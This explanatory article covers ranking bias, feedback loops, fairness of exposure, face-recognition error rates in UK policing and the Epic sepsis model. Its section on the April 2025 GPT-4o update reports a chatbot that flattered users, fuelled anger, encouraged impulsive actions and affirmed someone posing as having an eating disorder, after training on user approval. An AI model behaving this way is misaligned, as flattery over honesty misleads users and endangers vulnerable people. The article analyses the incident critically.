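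In *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, Gong, Ai and colleagues (2026) treat examination and trust as separate causes of clicks. During training, they penalise a model if its relevance scores contain information about either. On Yahoo's data with both biases, their method scored 0.740 (1 is a perfect ranking), compared with 0.715 for an older method that learns weights and relevance together. With ranking bias alone, their method led the best competitor by only 0.005. Its estimates of examination probabilities were still wrong by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.25 for the older method. In the example of 40 and 30 clicks, an error of that size would raise the estimate from 0.5 to 0.74, just short of the 0.75 at which the correction stops working.

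Differences between users cause another error in estimating relevance. Niu and colleagues imagine a search made by only one person, who looks at the second result 50% of the time, while the average user does so 40% of the time. If that result has a relevance of 0.6, it gets clicks in 30% of page views, and dividing by the average user's 40% gives an estimate of 0.30/0.4 = 0.75. The error arises because people differ both in how they read and in what they search for. If everyone made the same searches, using the average would give the correct relevance.

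Using each person's own examination probability would fix this, but clicks from impatient users would then get very large weights. Niu and colleagues average the probabilities over the people who make a particular search. Suppose half of them look at a result 90% of the time and the other half 10%. With individual weights, a click from the first group counts 1.1 times and a click from the second counts 10 times. With the average of 50%, every click counts twice, and for a result that everyone finds relevant, the variance falls from about 4.6 to 1 per page view. The method still assumes that everyone agrees on what is relevant, and the site has to keep track of how different people read the results.

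Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva (2026), in *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank Systems*, correct for position bias without using examination probabilities. They first predict where the old ranker would have placed each item from its features, then use the difference between the predicted and actual positions to correct the click model. The method requires no shuffling, and they report better rankings than existing methods on both public and industrial data. But it has to assume instead that the old ranker was more erratic in some cases, such as new items or rare searches, than in others.

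### Estimates with a margin of error

These methods all give a single number for each position and item, without showing how reliable it is. In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) instead estimate a range of plausible values. An item like B in the two-tower example should get a wide range, because its relevance could be low or high depending on the effect of second place.

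In simulations with five positions, their ranges centred on the true examination probabilities, whereas a conventional model underestimated the first three. Their model also predicted new clicks better. They point out, however, that enough training would in theory shrink every range to a single point, even if the data didn't justify that confidence. They avoid this by stopping early or by rewarding uncertainty during training. The ranges are therefore useful as a warning, but a site shouldn't treat them as exact margins of error.

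### Assumptions that clicks can't test

Gong and colleagues list three assumptions behind inverse propensity weighting: every relevant item has some chance of being seen, a click reflects relevance once the item is seen, and no unrecorded factor influences both. They add that errors in the examination probabilities generally can't be detected from the clicks.

Experiments can check part of this. Swapping several pairs of items would reveal the kind of trust bias described above, because some items would lose a larger share of their clicks than others. Moving a few items up from far down the list would give users a chance to see them.

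Unrecorded factors are harder to rule out. For example, people who read as far as tenth place may be fussier, and would have rejected most of the top results too. An item in tenth place would then get fewer clicks both because fewer people saw it and because those who did were harder to please. Even swapping results at random would measure only the two effects combined.

Swaps also cannot show whether people were glad they clicked. An article with a misleading headline attracts clicks in first place and in fifth, and inverse propensity weighting would correctly estimate how often people who see the headline click on it. To measure their satisfaction, the site needs other evidence, such as how long they stayed or what they say when asked.

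## Do small advantages grow when a system learns from its own users?

When a system keeps retraining on clicks, its rankings help produce the data it learns from next. This is called a feedback loop. Suppose a news site has two equally good articles, A and B, which start with one click each. The site shows each visitor one article, chosen at random with probability proportional to its clicks so far, and every visitor clicks on the article they see.

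The first visitor is equally likely to see either article. If the visitor sees A, A then has two of the three clicks, and its chance of appearing next rises to 2/3. If A appears again, its chance rises to 3/4.

Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. Someone draws a ball at random from an urn with one red and one black ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The share of red balls eventually settles at a random value, and from this start every value is equally likely. So although the two articles are equally good, there is a 50% chance that one of them ends up with at least three quarters of the clicks.

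Early luck lasts because nothing pulls the shares back to 50%. If A has 70% of the clicks, it has a 70% chance of getting the next one, so on average its share stays at 70%. Later clicks also move the share less, and the 1,001st changes it by less than 0.1 percentage points. An editor who saw A's share hold steady for months might reasonably conclude that readers preferred it.

If the site shows both articles until each has ten clicks, and only then uses clicks to choose which one to show, the chance of such a lopsided result falls from 50% to about 2%.

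### The Music Lab experiment

Nobody can rerun the history of a hit song to see whether it might have flopped, so Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran several copies of an online music market at once. On their website, 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

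There were two experiments with about 7,000 people each. In both, about 1,400 people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The team divided the others at random among eight "worlds" of about 700 people, who could also see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads. In the first experiment the songs appeared in random order, and in the second the eight worlds sorted them by downloads. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, compare the results:

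| In the worlds with download counts | Random order | Sorted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening to the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of listening to a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient of downloads | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 if every song has the same number of downloads and close to 1 if one song has them all. In the second experiment, it was only 0.19 among the people who saw no download counts.

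Popularity also became harder to predict. One song came first in one world and fortieth in another, according to Watts, quoted in Cornell Alumni Magazine. A song's share of downloads varied about 50% more between worlds in the second experiment than in the first, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Salganik and colleagues found that the songs people liked best without seeing any counts still rarely did badly, and the least liked rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

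The sorted list displayed popular songs' high download counts and also placed those songs near the top, and the results don't separate the two effects. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* and found that other people's choices affected which songs participants tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Similarly, a hotel's position on Expedia affected clicks but not bookings after a click. Counting downloads instead of listens didn't prevent the loop, because a song that nobody tries gets no downloads.

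Salganik and Watts repeated the second experiment with 2,930 people, most of them over 35, in two worlds with download counts and one without. Success was about as unequal as before, but more predictable. These participants listened to twice as many songs, and Salganik and Watts suspect that this kept good songs from going unnoticed.

*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment with 12,207 people in which researchers reversed the songs' popularity figures, so that the least popular songs seemed the most popular. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but not for the market as a whole.

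### Similar candidates, unequal exposure

A ranking can turn a small difference in relevance into a large advantage. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, imagine a job site that shows employers six applicants. Each applicant's relevance score is the share of employers who would find that applicant relevant. The three men score 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women score 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts all the men first.

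Exposure is the attention an item receives because of where it is placed. A common formula for it is

exposure = 1 / log2(1 + position)

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

The men get a total exposure of 2.13 and the women 1.17. The men's average relevance is only 4% higher, but they receive about 1.8 times the attention. (Singh and Joachims write that the women get 30% less exposure, but their formula gives 45% less.) If employers click on every relevant applicant they look at, the men get 1.9 times the clicks. A system that learned from those clicks without correcting for position would estimate that the men were nearly twice as relevant.

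The simplest remedy is to toss a coin for each employer to decide whether the men or the women are shown first. Both groups then get the same exposure on average. In this example, the remedy lowers the usual quality score (the sum of relevance × exposure) by about 0.55%.

Singh and Joachims find a cheaper mix with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under fixed constraints. They choose the probability P(i, j) that applicant i appears in position j, so as to maximise

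Σ P(i, j) × relevance of i × exposure of j

The probabilities must add up to 1 for each applicant and for each position, and the two groups must have equal average exposure. The site can always turn the answer into a mix of ordinary rankings and draw one for each user. For the job site, the best mix contains two rankings and lowers the score by about 0.4%.

Equal exposure lowers the ranking's score much more when the groups differ greatly in relevance. If one group's relevance values were 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 and the other's were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the score would fall by about a fifth. Making exposure proportional to average relevance would avoid wasting attention on the less relevant group, but it is impossible here. The first group is about 40 times as relevant as the second, and no order of six applicants can give it more than 1.8 times the second group's exposure.

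Singh and Joachims don't claim that one rule suits every site. A job applicant has a stronger claim to be seen than a library book does. Singh and Joachims also take the relevance scores as given. If the men were ahead only because 3% of employers were prejudiced against women, exposure proportional to relevance would carry some of that prejudice into the ranking.

The exposure figures can be wrong as well. In *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation*, Heuss and Sarvi (2022) point out that items affect one another, so a site can't always tell how much attention each will get. Their method mostly avoids rankings with unknown exposure, and in their tests this did not reduce relevance or fairness.

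A more basic problem with random mixes is that they can be fair across many lists but leave individual lists unfair. *Fairness in Information Access Systems (2021)* notes that a single short list often can't share exposure fairly, so researchers usually measure it over many lists. But it gives lists of job candidates as a case where each list might have to be fair. An employer with one vacancy may see only one list, and the women at the bottom gain little from having been at the top of another employer's list.

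### Patrols and crime records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. Officers then add the crimes they discover to those records, but they can discover crimes only where they go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes this using one officer, two districts and an urn of balls, each representing a district. Each day, a ball is drawn from the urn and the officer goes to that district. If the officer finds a crime, another ball for that district goes into the urn.

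If both districts have the same crime rate, this works like the news site, and the long-run split of patrols is arbitrary. If the rates differ even slightly, every patrol eventually goes to the district with more crime. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B. Ensign and colleagues' goal is to patrol in proportion to crime, which would send the officer to B 52.4% of the time. When patrols are evenly split, 52.4% of the new records do come from B. But these records increase B's patrols, which increases its records again. B's share of new records is always larger than its share of patrols, so its share of patrols keeps rising toward 100%.

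With rates this close, B's records would have to multiply about 2,000 times for its share of patrols to rise from half to two thirds. Over any realistic period, early luck would matter more than the difference in crime. The loop runs faster if the system discards old records, because new ones then make up more of the total. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use, and deleted about 1% of the records each day. The busier district should have received 56.7% of patrols, but it ended up with all of them when the records included only crimes that officers discovered themselves.

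Residents' reports weaken the loop because they come in regardless of where officers are. If reports and officers' discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives the busier Oakland district about 60% of patrols, much closer to the correct 56.7%. This assumes that residents report crime equally readily everywhere. Ensign and colleagues also simulated PredPol, a commercial system, using a 180-day window of records. It still seemed prone to runaway feedback even when many reports were included.

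Their correction discards more of the discoveries from places that officers visit more often. Suppose an officer spends 90 days in area A and 10 in area B, and finds a crime on 10% of days in each. The records will show nine crimes in A and one in B. Discarding 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B leaves 0.9 for each, on average. This is closely related to inverse propensity weighting, but it uses the chance of a patrol instead of the chance that a user looks at an item. Reports from residents don't need this correction, so none of them are discarded.

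In the simulations, the correction moved both the urn and PredPol to roughly the right shares, although PredPol's predictions still varied a lot. Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may not work if discoveries and reports don't follow the true crime rate, and they cite considerable evidence that reporting is uneven. The method also can't correct for officers who stop people more readily in one district than another.

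Simulations with real crime records give more mixed results. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing (2026)* tested three systems on data from Baltimore. Racial disparities grew in most scenarios, but not when changes in the crime data shifted police attention to other neighbourhoods. The systems also responded differently to the feedback loop.

Proof is harder to find in actual patrols. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation (2026)*, a paper on police AI in the UK, names a West Midlands Police model for knife crime as a deployed example of such systems. It also cites a Markup investigation that found American software often made far more predictions for neighbourhoods that were not mostly white. A feedback loop could explain this, but so could biased policing that predated the software.

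### The GPT-4o update

Chatbots can also learn from their users' approval. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT responded with lines celebrating hunger.

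OpenAI combines several reward signals to score answers during reinforcement learning. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

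Suppose, for example, that a frank answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval makes up 10% of the total and quality the rest, the frank answer wins 7.7 to 6.3. If approval's share rises to half and nothing else changes, the flattering answer wins 7.5 to 6.5.

OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and usage, so it was a poor check on a model trained to win approval. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

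By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (2025)*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The company then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testers and planned to let volunteers try some models early.

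OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish how much the thumbs-up data had contributed. The feedback loop also had little time to run. If the update had stayed in place, people who enjoyed the flattery might have kept using ChatGPT and rated the next version, while others left. The incident is good evidence that training on approval can make a model worse, but it doesn't show that the effect would have kept growing.

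### Search engines and field evidence

In some real systems, the loop is weaker than simple models predict. Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues (2006), in *The egalitarian effect of search engines*, set out to measure a loop that many researchers expected to find on the web. Search engines favour pages with many links, so more people discover those pages and link to them. The team found that clicks fell with a page's rank to the power 1.63, and that rank depended on links to the power 1.1. Together these give

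traffic ∝ links^(1.63 × 1.1) ≈ links^1.8

A site with ten times as many links should then get about 63 times as many visits, compared with ten times as many if people only followed links from page to page. But across 28,164 sites, ten times the links brought less than ten times the visits.

A search returns only the pages that match it, but the simple model had assumed that every page competes with every other. A guide to repairing an unusual accordion might rank millionth on the whole web and still come first among the twelve pages about that accordion. When Fortunato and colleagues added realistic numbers of search results to their model, its predictions matched the data well.

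The traffic figures came from people who had installed a particular browser toolbar, and they included visits that didn't come from search. The study also couldn't compare the web with one without search engines, so the claim that search makes traffic more equal depends on a model of how people would browse without it. But the explanation may also explain why the loop was so strong in the Music Lab, where every listener chose from the same 48 songs. On the web, different searches produce different lists, so a popular site doesn't have an advantage in all of them.

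*The Diversity Paradox revisited (2026)* describes how recommenders can widen each person's choices while concentrating total demand. Suppose ten people each read two books that nobody else reads, and a recommender then leads all ten to read the same bestseller. Each person has now read three books, but a third of all reading goes to one title. Whether the recommender has increased diversity depends on whether one measures the range of books each person reads or how total reading is spread across titles.

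The paper also notes that simulations depend on assumptions that may not hold in practice, while field studies often cover only short periods and depend on what platforms allow. These limitations weaken the evidence on feedback loops, which may take months or years to develop.

In a field experiment reported in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions (2026)*, an intervention gave the recommender fresh data about its users, and the feedback loop helped correct its wrong estimates of what they liked. Such a loop can spread corrections as well as early errors, provided that the new data include more than reactions to the old recommendations.

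*The Lock-in Hypothesis (2025)* found early signs that the diversity of ideas in people's chatbot messages about values fell faster after a new GPT version replaced an old one. One would expect this if people adopt ideas from a chatbot and the next version learns from their messages. But a new version may also attract different users or lead people to use it for different tasks, which could reduce diversity without this feedback loop.

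## How can a test hide errors that fall on one group?

OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in the GPT-4o update because none of them measured it. A test can also measure the right thing and still miss a serious fault if few of its cases come from the people affected, as with the clinic's older visitors. The overall score can even make the worse program look better. Suppose one group makes up 5% of a benchmark, and a face-analysis program gets 30% of that group's cases wrong but only 1% of everyone else's. Its overall error rate is 2.45%. A rival that gets 3% wrong for everybody has a higher rate, so a buyer who compares only the totals will choose the program that gets 30% of one group's cases wrong.

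### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed in *Gender Shades* (2018) that this had happened with commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They first checked who was in two well-known face benchmarks, IJB-A and Adience. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience, while darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% and 7.4%.

Buolamwini and Gebru then built a more even test set from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They counted Fitzpatrick types I to III as lighter skin and IV to VI as darker. Darker-skinned women were now 21.3% of the total. These are the error rates of the three programs they tested:

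| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The older benchmark, Adience, could make the same faults look much smaller. With the same error rates for each group, weighted by the group's share of Adience, Microsoft's overall error would be 2.7% instead of 6.3%, and IBM's would be 6.6% instead of 12.1%.

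Separating the results by skin type alone, or by gender alone, would also have hidden part of the problem. Face++ was as accurate on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, and its errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women. An average over everyone with darker skin would have made it look mediocre for both the men and the women.

The companies improved quickly. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. These results suggest that the fault could be fixed and that public embarrassment helped. But the first three companies knew by then what kind of photographs the test contained,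 and may have improved more on those than on other pictures.

### The US government's tests

Guessing someone's gender is a different task from recognising who they are, and a program could be good at only one of them. The main evidence on recognition comes from NIST, which tests algorithms that developers submit. Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka reported the best-known results in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), which covered 189 algorithms and 18.27 million photographs.

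The rate of false positives (reporting two different people as the same person) often varied between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. False positives were generally most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. False negatives varied much less. Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data is one cause. Some of the most accurate search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false positives, so the gap isn't inevitable.

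Large gaps remain in more recent results. The top-performing system as of March 2025 had a false positive rate 358 times higher for West African women over 65 than for Eastern European men between 35 and 50, according to a Federation of American Scientists figure cited in CaraComp's article *Facial recognition technology* (2026). CaraComp sells face-comparison software.

That ratio compares two extreme groups and doesn't show how common the errors are. If the men's rate were one in a million, the women's would be 358 in a million. That rate would hardly matter for unlocking a phone, but it would matter a great deal in a police search, where the software compares one face with millions of others.

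### Two error rates in a police search

British police can run such a search in the Police National Database. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps a still from a security camera, and the software returns the most similar faces among about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test reports around 25,000 searches a month.

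The test itself is in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory recruited 401 people, mostly through agencies for actors and extras, and took several photographs of each. It searched for them in a database of about 180,000 custody images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people and of men and women. In 3,513 searches the database contained another photograph of the person, and in 3,914 it did not. The two kinds of search give two separate measures:

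- hit rate = searches that return the right person / searches for people who are in the database
- false positive identification rate = searches that return anybody / searches for people who are not in the database

When the laboratory set no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. All groups had nearly the same hit rate, so a test that measured only hit rates would have found no bias, even with a balanced set of faces. But without a threshold, the software also returns somebody whenever the person searched for isn't in the database, and all of those results are wrong.

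With a threshold, it returns only faces whose similarity score is high enough. The next table converts the laboratory's false positive identification rates into false returns per 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database:

| Threshold | Hit rate, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
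| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.4 | 40 | 55 | 4 | 99 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 24 | 186 | 237 | 62 | 385 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 116 | 437 | 510 | 268 | 716 |

At 0.80, the setting the laboratory chose for comparing groups, the rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The figure for Black people combines 0.4% for men with 9.9% for women. As in *Gender Shades*, the average for a whole ethnic group hides most of the difference. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

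These numbers come from few people. The test included 60 Black women, and their 9.9% rate has a margin of error of about 5 points. The rate for white people has a standard error as large as the rate itself, as you would expect if one person accounted for all the false returns. The gap is real, but its exact size is quite uncertain, including the widely quoted ratio of almost 100 between Black and white women.

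As with the clinic's alerts, the share of matches that are wrong also depends on how common true cases are. A true case here is a search for someone who is in the database. Take 1,000 searches for Black women at a threshold of 0.80. If 500 of the women are in the database, about 497 searches find the right person and 50 return only wrong matches. If only 100 are in it, 99 searches find the right person and 89 return only wrong matches. The same number of searches for white women, with 100 in the database, would give 99 correct results and one false one. The hit rate is about 99% in all three cases.

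### From the laboratory to the national database

The Home Office's summary reports that, at the threshold police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. It also says the software is more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". Neither the Home Office nor the National Police Chiefs' Council has disclosed the threshold. But the hit rate in the table is only 97.4% at 0.85, so if the 99% figure comes from this test, the police threshold would be about 0.80 or lower, where the groups differ most.

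The real database also has about 106 times as many images, and every extra image is another chance of a false return. If each comparison were independent, a false return rate of r in the test would become

1 − (1 − r)^106

A rate of 0.04% would rise to about 4%, and a rate of 4% to about 99%. This probably exaggerates the increase, because the same few faces seem to cause many of the false returns, and the national database is unlikely to be one-third Asian and one-third Black, as the test database was. Still, this calculation is a reason not to treat 40 in 1,000 as the rate in actual police work.

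The laboratory's photographs were also mostly sharp and well posed, unlike many from security cameras. Poorer images change the scores of both correct and incorrect matches, and the laboratory notes that police may have to adjust the threshold for such images.

A false return harms the person in the database who is wrongly returned and may become a suspect. That person is usually, but not always, of the same ethnicity and sex as the unknown person in the picture. The laboratory therefore also counted which groups the top candidates in the false results belonged to. With a threshold of 0.70 and equal numbers of searches for each group, 37% of these candidates were Black women and 4% were white men. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match the people police arrest, Black women made up 9% and white men 29%.

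The laboratory concludes that who is searched for can matter more than the algorithm's bias. That is true of the totals, but the false top candidates were still not proportionate to arrests. In the arrest figures the laboratory used, Black women were about 1% of the total and Asian men about 7%, yet Asian men made up 27% of the false top candidates. White men were 69% of arrests and 29% of false top candidates. The shares in the national database would also differ, since it holds fewer photographs of some groups.

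### The fight over the threshold

Police chiefs knew of the bias for more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the chiefs received the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to the council's documents, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%.

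At 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from 14,000 searches with possible matches to 3,500. Forces said that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit. The loss could be serious, because a possible match can point detectives towards a violent offender they could not otherwise identify, and police also use the system to identify missing and dead people. Another argument for the system is its speed. The Home Office's *Police use of Facial Recognition* (2023) describes identifications that take minutes instead of around fourteen days.

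Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He also pointed out that false matches waste police time. This second objection applies even if the forces judge the technology only by whether it produces useful leads.

We can't settle the argument from the figures of 56% and 14%, because they combine right and wrong matches. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed all the false returns and lowered the hit rate by about 7 percentage points. The much larger fall in matches from police searches might mean that most of the lost matches were wrong. Or it might mean that blurred pictures give even the right person a low score, in which case the higher threshold removed many correct matches. Police could find out by checking a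 few hundred of the matches that the higher threshold would have removed to see how many led to the right person.

A high threshold can also affect groups unequally. At 0.90, the hit rate was 97.9% for Asian people, 91.3% for white people and 86.9% for Black people. This gap is much less worrying for innocent people in the database, because the search produced no false returns at this setting. But it would fail more often when police were trying to identify a missing Black person.

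The secrecy also drew criticism. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, had learned of the bias only the week before it published its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing.

### Officers as the safeguard

The Home Office's main defence is that software never makes the decision. A trained operator compares the faces by eye, then an investigating officer reviews the match and looks for other evidence. Police treat a result as intelligence, meaning a lead to follow up, not proof. After the test, they reissued their training and guidance to remind staff of this.

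These checks must stop some errors, but the laboratory did not test how many, because it ran the searches without operators. The operator's task is also difficult, because the faces to reject are the ones the software found most similar among millions of photographs.

By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to police documents Wilding and Boffey saw. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, quoted by DIGIT, said the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design". Nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match. A person who answers a few questions and goes home may never learn that a search returned their name, and so may have no reason to complain.

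The Home Office asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary to examine how police forces used the system, and the inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's coverage, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and that they had to make further enquiries before acting on it. Others knew this but made too few enquiries. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action.

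Inspectors also found that users had submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, and that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. A safeguard the Home Office relied on was sometimes missing, and a biased list of candidates does most harm when nobody checks it properly. The findings don't show how often a wrong match led to an arrest.

CaraComp, citing the inspectorate, reports 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match, compared with 56% in the earlier police documents. A lower threshold could explain the rise, but so could clearer pictures or a different way of counting. CaraComp also says the inspectorate found incomplete records. Without records of what happened after each match, forces can't work out how many were right, and a person wrongly suspected can't trace the reason.

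The data regulator's audits had found similar weaknesses. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that compliance was inconsistent, with gaps in supervision, training and record-keeping.

Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the police chiefs' council, welcomed the inspectorate's recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities". Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that in 2025 the inspectorate recommended that forces check images against the available databases before closing any investigation. These extra searches would probably solve some crimes, but they could also include more pictures of people who have never been in custody, and every match for such a person is false.

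### The replacement algorithm

The government has bought a new algorithm from the company Idemia for a national face-matching service. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's tests reports that the algorithm was highly accurate at settings where there was no significant difference between groups. The Home Office planned to begin operational tests in early 2026 and, according to Wilding and Boffey, expected the algorithm to enter service that year.

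NIST's results make it plausible that better software could reduce false returns without losing so many correct matches. But showing no statistically significant differences is an easy standard to meet, since small tests miss small differences. The old algorithm also meets it at a threshold of 0.85, where Black women had 12 false returns per 1,000 searches and white people had none. The laboratory judged the differences there too small to be significant given the number of people it had tested.

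The old algorithm therefore also had settings with little measured bias, but police went back to a lower threshold because the higher one produced too few matches. The Home Office promises to monitor the new algorithm's accuracy and fairness in use, but leaves changes to the national settings to the police as "a matter of operational policy". Police could lower the threshold again under the same pressure for more leads.

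Outside control may become stronger. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the government's response to a public consultation, sets out plans for a law on these systems and an independent body that could enforce standards. To judge a threshold, that body would need to know the setting, the false return rate for each group on a database of realistic size, and how many matches were right.

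## Why does a high test score not guarantee good results in use?

Even a test with plenty of people from every group can misrepresent how well a system will perform in use. Suppose the clinic retests its symptom checker on equal numbers of older and younger patients. The test sets the wrong task if it gives the program a doctor's tidy notes instead of the vague messages that visitors type. It uses the wrong outcome measure if it counts any answer that matches the diagnosis on file as right, even when that diagnosis is mistaken. It may also leave out the visitors, who have to understand the advice and decide whether to follow it.

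### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's severe reaction to an infection damages its organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems makes the records software used by 56% of US hospitals and health systems. It offers a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold.

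Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. AUC is the chance that the model scores a patient with sepsis higher than one without. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by 2021, when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. In 183 cases it caught a patient with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one such patient.

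The main disagreement was over the outcome measure. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from hospital bills and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by flagging cases doctors have already recognised. Singh's team used a definition closer to Medicare's and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh called Epic's definition of sepsis imprecise and of little clinical use, but he did not call the company's analysis wrong.

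According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it reduces false positives. A higher threshold would reduce false positives, but it would also miss more than 67% of sepsis cases, and it wouldn't change the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked more closely at when the model predicted well. They used data from 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that staff already suspected sepsis.

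| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient went home | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that staff suspected it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did no better than picking patients at random, since 5% of all patients had sepsis. Researchers call this problem label leakage, meaning that the inputs contain traces of the answer. An order for a blood culture, for example, reflects a doctor's opinion that the patient may have sepsis. Jenna Wiens, who led the study, suspects that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

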